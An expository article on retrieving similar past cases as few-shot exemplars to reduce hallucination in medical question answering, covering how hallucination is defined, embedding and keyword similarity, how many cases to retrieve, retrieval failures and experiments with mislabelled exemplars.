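# Retrieving similar past cases to reduce hallucination in medical question answering

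## Hallucination, retrieval and labelled cases

Retrieving similar past cases is a way to improve medical answers from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. From a collection of questions that experts have already answered, a search program selects the few most similar to the new one and adds them to the model's prompt as examples. Developers use the technique chiefly to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things that are false or unsupported.

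In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-WV 2025*, Karim and Uzuner (2025) report an example from wound care, in which a patient sends a clinician a photograph of a wound with a question. Their system used Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model from Meta that accepts images and text. With instructions alone, the model marked the wound as infected and told the patient that antibiotics might be needed. Karim and Uzuner class this as a hallucination because the model asserted an infection without any sign of one. When they added two similar past cases to the prompt, the same model marked the wound as not infected and advised saline cleaning and a dry dressing. They picked the example by hand, and it does not show why the output changed.

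### Kinds of medical hallucination

Definitions of hallucination differ in breadth. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes any misleading medical content that a model generates. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 studies, considers whether the output is faithful to the training data, the context or the truth. A workable definition for medical questions is content that a model states as fact and that is false or has no support in the input, the patient's record or medical knowledge. This includes over-claims, such as the model's statement that the wound in the photograph was infected. The model had no grounds for the statement, so it would be a hallucination even if the wound had turned out to be infected.

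Fabrication is the most familiar kind of hallucination. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a model that recommends "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist, and *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, gives made-up diseases and research citations as further examples. Other errors can be detected only by checking the patient's record. Amoxicillin is suitable for many infections, but not for the patient in another of Kim and colleagues' examples, whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. *CuraView* (2026) bases its classification on this kind of contradiction, comparing each sentence of a clinical document with the patient's record rather than with general medical knowledge.

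A model can also go wrong with every relevant fact in front of it. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, describe a patient whose doctors first suspected pneumonia and later confirmed heart failure. Asked for the final diagnosis, the model answered pneumonia. This is faulty reasoning, and it may be commoner than outright invention. Liao and colleagues collected 348 wrong answers that BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, gave to questions about hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4o, which they used to sort the errors, found incomplete reasoning in 82.2% of them and fabricated sources in only 5.2%. (The labels overlap, and they come from a model, not from clinicians.)

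Omissions are harder to classify. In another of Liao and colleagues' examples, the model lists two of a patient's discharge drugs but leaves out two others, including the blood thinner warfarin. Liao and colleagues count this as a hallucination, although nothing on the list is false. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* treats hallucination, inaccuracy and omission as separate categories. A stroke study, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, also separates hallucinations from omissions, and found rates of 33.6% and 38.5% respectively when a single model worked alone. Counting them separately seems better, since an omission is not a claim and may need a different remedy.

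A generic answer is a different fault, because it may be true. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, answered with the statement that vitamin C is a water-soluble vitamin with a role in immune function. The statement is correct but doesn't answer the question. They classify it as a hallucination because it misreads the question, and such misreadings make up 76% of their 10,000 test items. Under that definition, a change that only made answers more relevant would lower the measured hallucination rate. The seven-part classification in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) even includes failure to follow instructions, so a formatting error could count as a hallucination. Published rates should therefore be reported with their definitions. For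 medical summaries alone, they range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*.

### Prompts, exemplars and embeddings

A language model starts from a text called the prompt and repeatedly chooses a likely next piece of text, given all the text so far. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only instructions and the new question. Few-shot prompting adds exemplars, which are labelled cases that each pair a past question, note or image with an expert's answer or annotations. If x is the new question, y a possible answer and C the set of exemplars, a zero-shot answer depends on the probability P(y | x) and a few-shot answer on P(y | C, x). The exemplars change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model retains nothing once the prompt is gone.

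Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* that early developers either wrote exemplars by hand or drew them at random from the training data, then used the same set for every query. This is called fixed few-shot prompting. Random few-shot prompting makes a new random draw for each query. Retrieved few-shot prompting selects exemplars by their similarity to the query from a case store, which is a searchable collection of labelled cases.

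Similarity here usually means closeness between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate neural network called an encoder computes from a text or an image. The encoder is trained so that items with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. For example, "my cut is hot and red" would land near "the wound looks inflamed", though they share no words. The search program embeds every stored case in advance, embeds the new question when it arrives, and returns the k nearest cases. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes this as taking the k cases (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the highest score s(x, xᵢ), where x is the new question, xᵢ is a stored question and yᵢ is its answer. The score does not depend on yᵢ, so a case with a poor answer ranks just as high as one with a good answer to the same question. The paper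 also warns that similarity may be an inaccurate guide to how much an exemplar helps.

### Documents and cases

Retrieval for language models became popular as a way of looking up documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. For a question x, a retriever ranked the passages z by how well their embeddings matched that of the question, and a second network, the generator, produced an answer y from the question and a passage together. In one version the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the top passages:

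p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system gave more weight to passages that better matched the input. Lewis and colleagues trained its question encoder and generator jointly on pairs of questions and answers, without marking which passage was the right one. Human raters compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, each with one question written by the RAG system and one by a generator of the same type without retrieval. The raters judged the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other more factual in 7.1%.

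Later systems often drop the joint training and paste the retrieved text into the prompt of a ready-made model. According to Basu and Huynh, that text in health care typically comes from medical databases, guidelines or journal articles, and in some systems from the patient's own electronic record. Karim and Uzuner also call their wound-care system RAG, but it retrieves cases of other patients' wounds.

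Guidelines, patient records and past cases support an answer in different ways. If a model tells a pregnant patient to avoid a certain drug, a guideline can support the claim that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and her record can support the claim that she is pregnant. A past case shows how an expert answered a similar question about another patient. The expert's reply may well contain sound medicine that the model can reuse, but it was advice for one situation and cannot establish any fact about the new patient. Developers use "grounding" for all three, meaning that they tie the answer to material in the prompt that supports or constrains it, though past cases mostly constrain it.

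In the infection example, the corrected answer may reflect better use of the photograph, or the model may have copied the two labels shown with it. Experts had labelled 325 of the 384 wounds in the training and validation data as not infected, 20 as infected and 39 as unclear, so two cases drawn at random would both be labelled "not infected" about seven times in ten. Copying labels would therefore give the right answer for most patients but the wrong one for many of those who do have an infection.

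### From trivia questions to hospital notes

Researchers began using similarity search to choose exemplars for large language models soon after RAG appeared. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 at judging the sentiment of a text ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% over five random sets of exemplars. They then replaced the random exemplars with each query's nearest neighbours. With 64 exemplars per query, this raised the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, from 28.6% to 41.6%. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, a quiz set, where their best encoder raised the score from 59.2% to 62.4% and a general-purpose encoder without extra training on sentence comparison lowered it to 57.5%.

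Part of the improvement came from exemplars that nearly contained the answer. One test question asked which garden had served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, and the store held nearly the same question with the answer that it was the Persian style. GPT-3 also contributed, since copying the nearest stored answer scored only 24.0%. But a trivia answer stays true whoever asks, whereas the label for one patient's wound may be wrong for another's. *Dr.ICL* (2023) distinguishes the knowledge an exemplar supplies for a particular query from its demonstration of how to do the task. For questions about an individual patient, much of the benefit of that supplied knowledge is lost.

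Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments is closer to clinical work, because GPT-3 had to turn a table of facts into a sentence, much as a hospital system might turn a record into a summary. Given random exemplars, it wrote that a basketball player had averaged 23.5 points in his senior year at the University of Texas, though neither the year nor the university was in the table. Given similar exemplars, it reported his points, rebounds and assists, all of which were in the table. These exemplars held no information about the player, but they showed what a sentence of this type normally contains, which seems to have made GPT-3 less likely to invent details. The average score on BLEU, which measures the words and phrases shared with a reference text, rose from 28.4 to 40.3 over the whole set.

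Clinical researchers took up the method within a few years. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues tested eight models on four summarization tasks, from radiology reports to doctor-patient conversations, and chose exemplars with PubMedBERT, an encoder for biomedical text. Ten physicians rated the summaries from the best adapted models equal to those of medical experts in 45% of cases and superior in 36%. This result compares the best combination of model and method with people, so it doesn't measure what similar exemplars add over random ones. In *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-WV 2025* (2025), Durgapraveen, Sivasankaran and colleagues entered the same wound-care competition as Karim and Uzuner with a version they called mined prompting. Liao and colleagues have since built a case store from a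 model's past mistakes and their corrections.

### Small datasets and three claimed gains

Much of the method's appeal is that it needs few cases. Van Veen and colleagues' smallest dataset held 126 conversations, and the wound-care training set holds 279 cases. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the labelled cases and changes its weights. Luo and colleagues point out that this takes computing power, enough labelled data and access to the weights, which the owners of commercial models may not grant. Fine-tuning also risks overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its few training cases. In the wound data, for example, 330 of the 384 labelled wounds are traumatic, while arterial and venous ulcers appear once each. Liao and colleagues add that treatment guidelines change, and a fine-tuned model then goes out of date. A case store is easier to revise,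 because its owner can add and delete cases without training anything.

Retrieval can only find rare cases that are already in the store. If the store has one arterial ulcer, the next patient with an arterial ulcer gets one good exemplar, and the second exemplar has to be some other wound. Karim and Uzuner also decided against fine-tuning in advance, so they argue for retrieval but have no results comparing the two. Work on hospital summaries gives some support to each approach. In *Harmonising the Clinical Melody* (2024), fine-tuning significantly improved three open models when they were trained on a reasonably large clinical dataset. In *A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization* (2024), five clinicians strongly preferred summaries from GPT-4 with exemplars to those from a fine-tuned Llama 2, but GPT-4 was already the far stronger model, so the exemplars cannot explain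 all of that preference.

Karim and Uzuner expected retrieved cases to make answers "stay close to the data, avoid generic responses, and follow the required output format." Developers generally claim these gains for the method, and each needs its own evidence. "The data" could mean the new patient's photograph and message, or the answers in the case store. Overlap metrics score answers by how closely their wording matches an expert's, so a model that picked up the clinicians' style would score higher even if its statements were no more accurate.

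The second gain combines fewer generic statements with fewer fabricated ones, and improving one can worsen the other. In one of Karim and Uzuner's examples, the model's zero-shot answer is that healing depends on care, but with retrieved cases it gives a healing time of about two to three weeks. The specific answer is more useful if it is right. If the figure comes from another patient's wound in a retrieved case, however, the model has replaced a vague but true statement with a fabrication. Telling which has happened requires a clinician or the later course of the wound.

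Format is the easiest of the three to check. A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. For infection, the wound-care schema allows infected, not infected or unclear. In the same healing-time example, the model first entered the wound type as "trauma", which is not an allowed value, and with retrieved cases it entered "traumatic". An automated check of field values would count this as a corrected error, though a nurse would read the two words the same way.

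## Finding the cases most like the new one

All three gains depend on which cases the system adds to the prompt. Those cases depend on how a developer prepares the case store, measures similarity and sets k, the number of cases to retrieve.

### From case store to prompt

Cleaning the past cases matters because the model may copy their labels, including the wrong ones. In the wound data, Karim and Uzuner found "sole" where the list of allowed values has "foot-sole", and wounds labeled "no exudate" (no fluid) that were also labeled with a type of drainage. Hospital archives need more cleaning. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) retrieve past exchanges between patients and clinicians to help a model check drafted replies. They started with 246,588 message threads from Stanford Health Care, removed system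 messages and incomplete records, collapsed duplicates, and kept 146,681 exchanges.

The system then embeds only the question part of each case and keeps the expert's answer attached for later use. Karim and Uzuner embed the patient's message with MiniLM, a small general-purpose text encoder, and the photographs with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The embeddings go into two indexes built with FAISS, a software library that finds nearby embeddings quickly. A program could just as well compare the query with all 279 cases, but speed matters more in an archive like Stanford's, where Chen and colleagues embedded 220,739 messages.

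The new question has to go through the same encoder as the stored ones, because the numbers from different encoders have no common meaning. The usual score is cosine similarity, which *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) also uses to pick exemplars for reasoning problems:

cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

q is the embedding of the new question and x is that of a stored one. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

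Karim and Uzuner's system keeps the two highest-scoring cases. The prompt includes each case's photographs, the patient's message and the expert's answer. The new case comes last, and the model writes an answer for it.

### Combining text and images

Since each wound case has both a message and a photograph, the system needs one score from two similarities. Karim and Uzuner use a weighted average, which one can write as

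s = a · text + (1 − a) · image

where a is the weight on the text. They set a to 0.5. Suppose that a store holds three cases with these invented similarities to a new one:

| Stored case | Text similarity | Image similarity | Combined score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.610 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

A system that compares only the text picks A and C. When the text and image have equal weight, it picks B and C, replacing the patient whose message was the closest match with one whose wound looks more similar. B replaces A when a, the weight on the text, falls below about 0.58.

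Equally weighted encoders can still have unequal influence, because each spreads its similarities over its own range. A score of 0.8 may be exceptional from one encoder and ordinary from another. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three text encoders on the same pairs of phrases. They gave "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" similarities of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. There is even less reason to expect scores from text and image encoders to agree.

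Suppose the image encoder in the example had put its scores in a narrow band near the top of the scale, giving A 0.88, B 0.94 and C 0.90. The photographs would keep the same order of similarity, but the combined scores would be 0.85 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.825 for C, so the system would go back to picking A and C. The photographs would still have half the weight, but their scores would be too close together to have much effect on the result. A developer can avoid this by converting both sets of similarities to ranks or to a common scale before averaging them. Karim and Uzuner describe no such step, but they did try other weights, which partly makes up for it. Performance fell as they put more weight on the images, so they never tested retrieval by image alone.

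### What to compare

Durgapraveen and colleagues retrieve wound cases by text alone, using all-mpnet-base-v2, another general-purpose encoder. Chen and colleagues use the same encoder, and both teams compare questions with questions. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, look for errors in clinical notes, so they compare notes with notes. A note contains much more information than a patient's question, and its embedding combines the history, the test results and the plan. Changing one diagnosis in a long note may therefore hardly change the embedding.

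A system can also use the expert labels on stored cases when searching for similar ones. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, extract observations such as oxygen saturation from transcripts of nurses talking. They first retrieve candidates by transcript similarity, then rerank them with a score that gives a weight of 0.70 to transcript similarity, 0.25 to the similarity of summaries listing the names of the observations, and 0.05 to the share of words in common. They chose these weights on development data. The summary for a stored transcript comes from its expert labels, but a new transcript has no labels yet, and the paper does not explain what is used instead.

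Keyword search is the older alternative to embeddings. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word t of the query q that also appears in the stored text x:

BM25(q, x) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, x)(k₁ + 1) / [f(t, x) + k₁(1 − b + b · |x| / L)]

f(t, x) is the number of times the word t appears in the stored text x, |x| is the length of that text, and L is the average length in the store. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so "tetanus" counts for more than "wound". The developer sets the constants k₁, which controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and b, which controls how much long texts are penalized. The formula does not connect "hot and red" with "inflamed", but it fully counts an exact match on a drug name, which an embedding may not distinguish from similar names.

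Results for the two methods are mixed. In *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*, Ge, Das and colleagues (2025) had models mark the names of diseases, drugs and other items in five sets of texts. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. With GPT-4 and five exemplars, a keyword method called TF-IDF did best on three of the five sets. On one of these, BC5CDR, it scored 85.9%, against 83.4% for the embedding method SBERT and 78.0% for random exemplars. SBERT did better on Reddit posts, with 33.7% against 28.5%, perhaps because people there describe the same thing in many different words. With Llama 3 and ten exemplars from hospital notes, TF-IDF scored 55.6%, lower than both random exemplars (63.8%) and SBERT (71.6%).

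In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), embeddings consistently beat BM25, but the task was to find facts within one patient's record, so the result does not settle which method is better at finding similar patients. Some developers combine the two. In *MED-COPILOT*, Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) search 36,000 patient cases, half of them synthetic, by both keyword and embedding similarity. They tuned the balance between the two on 100 cases.

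There is little sign that encoders trained on medical text have an advantage over general-purpose ones. Ahmed and colleagues got better results from OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding-3-large than from the biomedical encoders BioClinicalBERT or SapBERT. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 retrieval methods on a store of 53,617 published case reports, and the general-purpose encoder BGE-large did better than the biomedical ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of medical training, since the encoders also differ in size and age.

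Chen and colleagues at Stanford first filter for past messages that match the new one in physician, department and specialty, then rank those by cosine similarity. The filter favours replies that follow local practice, such as how a clinic handles prescription renewals. But it also shrinks the pool, so a physician who has just joined the clinic may have no similar message on file, even if a colleague answered the same question last week.

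### How many cases to show

The number of exemplars varies from two to thirty in these systems:

| System | Cases in the store | How it measures similarity | Exemplars (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and Uzuner, wound care | 279 | text and image embeddings | 2 |
| Durgapraveen and colleagues, wound care | 279 | text embeddings | 5 or 25 |
| Chen and colleagues, patient messages | 146,681 | filters, then text embeddings | up to 5 |
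| Ahmed and colleagues, clinical notes | 2,189 | text embeddings | 10 |
| Karim and Uzuner, nursing transcripts | 122 | text embeddings and shared words | 30 |

Part of the variation comes from the context window, the maximum amount of text and images a model can take in at once. Karim and Uzuner stopped at two wound cases because two gave the best results on the validation set and because more cases, with their photographs, would not fit. The second reason is surprising, since they had chosen Llama 4 Scout partly for its long context window, and the limit may have come from their setup. Long documents can also fill the window without any images. The case reports in Lee and colleagues' store average 2,730 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the two models with windows of about 8,000 tokens could take no more than three each.

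Models also differ in how many cases they can use. Durgapraveen and colleagues tried 5 to 25 cases and chose 25 for the general-purpose model InternVL3-38B, but 5 for the medical model MedGemma-27B. In the nursing task, Karim and Uzuner tested 3 to 50 cases and found little change beyond 30. Thirty transcripts are already a quarter of that store, so retrieving that many mostly just excludes the least relevant cases.

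Retrieving more cases can improve one measure of accuracy while worsening another. In *MultiDx*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used BM25 to find similar patients among 13,092 published cases and asked the model DeepSeek-R1 for a ranked list of diagnoses. Without any retrieved cases, the correct diagnosis came first for 36.0% of patients and appeared in the top ten for 44.2%. Going from two retrieved cases to ten raised the first share from 36.8% to 39.3% but lowered the second from 55.9% to 52.3%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra cases add noise. Retrieving more cases also takes more computing, and ten cases used about 8,600 tokens per patient.

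The similarity of the retrieved cases and the number of them each affect performance. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 judged whether a new note contained an error with 71.7% accuracy when given one retrieved note, 71.2% when given ten random notes, and 72.9% when given ten retrieved notes. They also scored the model's corrections by closeness to a reference correction. One retrieved note lowered this score compared with giving no examples, while ten raised it. A number of examples that works well for one task may therefore work poorly for another, even with the same model and the same store of notes.

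### Would a clinician pick the same cases?

Most of these choices are justified by the quality of the final output. This tests the search only indirectly, because a strong model may do well despite poor exemplars. *MED-COPILOT* notes that no gold-standard dataset exists for testing whether a system retrieves similar patients.

Chen and colleagues had one board-certified physician review 56 patient messages, each with the five past exchanges their system had retrieved for it, 280 in all. The physician judged whether the exchanges were useful and ranked each set of five by helpfulness.

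Mean usefulness was 0.86. Chen and colleagues define this as the average share of a message's retrieved examples that the physician marked as helpful, which would mean about 240 of the 280 examples. Elsewhere they describe a single yes-or-no score for each set of five and report that 85.7% of the queries returned helpful references, which would mean 48 of the 56 queries. Both definitions fit the reported figure, but they make different claims, because under the second a set could count as useful with only one helpful example.

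The other measure, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five examples make ten pairs. If the physician's ranking differs from the program's only by swapping two neighbours, nine pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The average was 0.77, or slightly more than one disagreement per set of five.

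This is encouraging for such a simple method, but it is one physician's opinion. Chen and colleagues call the physician's task a "re-ranking", and if the examples appeared in the program's order, that order may have influenced the result. They also didn't compare the examples with random messages from the same physician and department, so the filter may explain much of the result. The physician saw only what the system had found, so the check can't show whether the system missed better examples.

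### Where the search goes wrong

Two cases that share nearly all their words can get a high similarity score even when one word, such as "no", reverses the meaning. The three encoders compared above gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that every model it tested gave higher average similarity to sentences with opposite meanings than to sentences that experts had rated as highly similar. That test set was small, but the problem has persisted. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that a version of CLIP barely separated "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) from "no pleural effusion" until it was trained further on statements with opposite meanings. If a patient writes that there is no pus, the system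 could therefore retrieve exemplars from patients who had pus, along with the advice those patients received.

Negation is only one such detail. According to *QureRadEmbed* (2026), the training of general-purpose encoders does not specify how much a difference in side, severity or measurement should matter. Its own encoder learns from radiology reports ranked by clinical agreement. Another approach is to train the retriever on which cases help the language model answer correctly. *Gradient-free Task-Conditioned Retrieval for On-Device In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one such method, EPR, which labels a candidate exemplar as good or bad according to how likely the model is to produce the correct answer after seeing it, then trains a retriever on those labels. This targets usefulness directly, but it needs many questions with known answers, which small medical datasets may lack.

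Long messages cause a related error. Chen and colleagues embed each message as a single block, which they acknowledge can obscure separate concerns. If a patient asks for a repeat prescription and mentions a new chest pain at the end, the nearest past messages may all be about prescriptions.

Rare conditions are harder still, because the search fills the prompt with distant cases unless the developer sets a minimum similarity. Deng and colleagues divided their test patients by whether the correct diagnosis appeared in the store. Retrieved cases raised the share of patients with the correct diagnosis in first place from 45.9% to 48.9% when it did, but lowered the share from 30.0% to 27.6% when it did not. The test sample had only 300 patients, so the fall amounts to seven patients at most, but we would expect such a fall if the model favoured diagnoses from the retrieved cases. Even when the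 store contains the right case, the search may miss it. Most of the 15 methods that Lee and colleagues tested put the relevant case report first less than half the time.

Karim and Uzuner report that cases retrieved by image similarity sometimes added noise when the images were only weakly related, but they do not describe the mismatches. CLIP learned from general pictures and captions, so it may match photographs by the limb, the lighting or the background as much as by the wound itself.

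Near-duplicates create the opposite problem, a match that is too close. If a test question is also in the case store, the search will find it and give the model the expert's answer, so the resulting score is a poor measure of how well the model would answer new patients. Chen and colleagues drew their test messages from the same archive that they embedded for retrieval, and do not mention excluding a message's own thread from the search. Without that exclusion, the top result would be the message itself, with a similarity of 1 and the clinician's reply attached. This could have inflated the physician's ratings as well.

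Lee and colleagues wrote each question from a published case report, changed details such as the patient's age, and deliberately kept the report among the 53,617 that the system could search. This fairly tests whether a system can find a known precedent, but the rise in GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 56% without retrieval to as much as 82% with it, applies to patients whose answer has already been published.

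Ahmed and colleagues used the usual safeguard of building their store only from the training notes. This removes exact overlap with the test set, but when two notes describe one patient or copy the same template, one can still end up in the store and the other in the test set. Splitting the data by patient and by date would catch more of these cases. A developer can also score the nearest stored answer unchanged, as Liu and colleagues did with trivia questions. If copying does almost as well as the model, the test set probably contains too many questions whose answers are already in the store.

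## What a model takes from the cases in its prompt

Suppose a wound-care system retrieves the case of a patient with a grazed knee. The case includes a photograph, the patient's message, a clinician's two-sentence reply recommending a saline rinse, and labels such as "traumatic" and "not infected". Even if the case is a good match, its benefit depends on what the model takes from it.

### Format, labels, style and link

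A model can take four things from an exemplar. The exemplar shows the output format, here a short reply followed by named fields. It shows some of the allowed labels, so the model is more likely to enter "traumatic" than "trauma". It shows the style and typical content of answers, here brief replies that mention saline. It also links an input to an answer by showing which labels and advice were given for a wound with a particular appearance.

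Only the link grounds the answer in the strong sense, because it makes the answer depend on the new patient's message and photograph. A model that learned everything except the link could send every patient a neat reply about saline and label every wound "not infected". It would still get the infection label right for most patients, because few of the wounds in the competition data are infected.

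Comparing retrieved exemplars with random ones roughly isolates the link. Random cases from the same store show the format, labels and style about equally well, so any advantage of similar cases should come mostly from the link. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten clinical notes as exemplars, its error detection was only 1.7 percentage points better with retrieved notes than with random ones. A more direct test is to corrupt one part of the exemplars and leave the rest unchanged.

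### Replacing correct labels with random ones

In the classic experiment of this kind, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*) used 26 datasets in which the model had to choose from a set of answers, for example by judging the sentiment of a text or answering a multiple-choice question. Each prompt normally held 16 exemplars. In one condition, every exemplar had its correct label. In another, they drew each label at random from the allowed ones, so a sentence of praise might be labelled "negative".

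The random labels lowered scores surprisingly little, by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Scores generally stayed above the zero-shot level. This held for nearly all of the six models, which ranged from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, though the two largest were run on only six of the 26 tests.

Other changes to the exemplars had larger effects. Replacing their inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Random words were still better than no labels, presumably because they showed that an answer should follow each input. Min and colleagues conclude that exemplars help mainly by showing the format, the allowed labels and the kind of text to expect. On this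 view, the model can already judge sentiment, and the exemplars only have to indicate the task.

However, random labels are a weak test of the link. In a task with two labels, about half will be correct by chance, so the exemplars don't show any particular rule and the model may fall back on what it learned in training. Making every label wrong is a stricter test. Min and colleagues tried this too, with two smaller models. In three of four comparisons, exemplars with only wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the improvement over zero-shot prompting. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly 10%.

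*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the experiments and found that this insensitivity to labels varied across settings. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels in two-label tasks. A model that scores 90% with correct exemplars should drop to about 10% if it consistently follows the flipped labels, and stay near 90% if it ignores them. The scores of small models fell only slightly, those of GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing, and those of larger models fell well below 50%. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped positive and negative labels, rotated the three labels of a logic task, and also concluded that small models cannot follow flipped labels.

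Larger models can learn the link between inputs and labels from exemplars, even when that link is wrong. These experiments used tasks with fixed sets of labels, so they do not cover the style of free-text answers. The labels also tended to have plain meanings. A model can use the label "negative" correctly without an exemplar, but it may need several to learn when clinicians label an infection "unclear". Correct labels could therefore matter more in a medical case store than they did in Min and colleagues' experiments.

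### Mislabelled medical cases

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, applied the same idea to medical text. Their benchmark, BioRAB, covers 11 datasets and five tasks: extracting facts from sentences, predicting how two items such as a drug and a gene are related, classifying text, answering exam questions, and judging whether a statement is consistent with a premise. They tested five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each dataset, they retrieved cases from its own training set, using BM25 keyword search or one of two embedding methods, Contriever and MedCPT.

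For eight of the datasets, they took the best combination of model and retriever and changed the store. One version had no labels, and three had wrong labels on 20%, 80% and 100% of the cases. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for five datasets. In ADE and GIT, the model has to give facts in three parts, such as a drug, the relation "dosage" and the dose. In SemClass, it judges whether a sentence supports such a fact. In SDoH, it sorts snippets about patients' social circumstances into categories such as housing and insurance. BioNLI is the consistency task.

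| Exemplars | ADE | GIT | SemClass | SDoH | BioNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.76 | 42.05 | 77.66 | 74.68 | 63.20 |
| Correct labels | 45.65 | 75.24 | 79.33 | 81.43 | 91.19 |
| No labels | 14.39 | 1.01 | 6.83 | 72.99 | 61.38 |
| 20% wrong labels | 45.06 | 73.03 | 73.33 | 75.50 | 87.62 |
| 80% wrong labels | 30.07 | 74.84 | 75.66 | 13.34 | 60.09 |
| All wrong labels | 39.98 | 74.81 | 77.66 | 0 | 58.52 |

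On ADE and GIT, the exemplars seem to have conveyed mostly format. Cases with wrong labels kept about 70% of the improvement on ADE and 99% on GIT, while cases without labels made the model perform worse than it did with no cases. In one example from Li and colleagues, the correct dose was "20-mg daily", but the model, given an unlabelled case, returned "rls symptoms that were initially caused by a 20-mg dail". It located the dose but got the start and end of the answer wrong. The SemClass score of 6.83 also suggests a problem with format. Guessing between the only two possible answers, true and false, would score about 50, so most of the outputs were probably not valid answers.

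These results may understate the importance of correct labels. Li and colleagues illustrate mislabelling only for true-or-false tasks, where they switch the answer. They do not explain how they altered a three-part fact. If they changed only the relation and kept the right drug and dose, the mislabelled example would still have been mostly correct.

The results on SDoH and BioNLI were the opposite. A model that classified about 75% of the SDoH snippets correctly on its own got none right when every retrieved label was wrong. It appears to have copied the label of the retrieved snippet. Copying every time would give a score of about 16 with 80% wrong labels (a fifth of 81.43), and the actual score was 13.34. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because it would give about 65 with 20% wrong labels, and the model scored 75.50.

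The difference between the tasks may come from whether a copied answer is likely to be right. Two snippets about unpaid rent probably belong in the same category, so the label of one is usually right for the other. In ADE, the answer has to name a drug from the new sentence, and a copied answer would normally name the wrong one. In wound care, a model can copy "not infected" from a similar case, but a useful reply also has to refer to the new patient's wound.

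Some of the other results are hard to interpret. On the relation dataset Hetionet, the score was higher with 20% wrong labels (94.80) than with correct ones (90.40). The ADE score was higher with all labels wrong than with 80% wrong, though the paper's text gives the score at 80% as around 10% and its table gives 30.07. On two other datasets, PHarmKG and Ade-corpus-v2, correct exemplars added only 0.4 points, which is two of the 500 test items.

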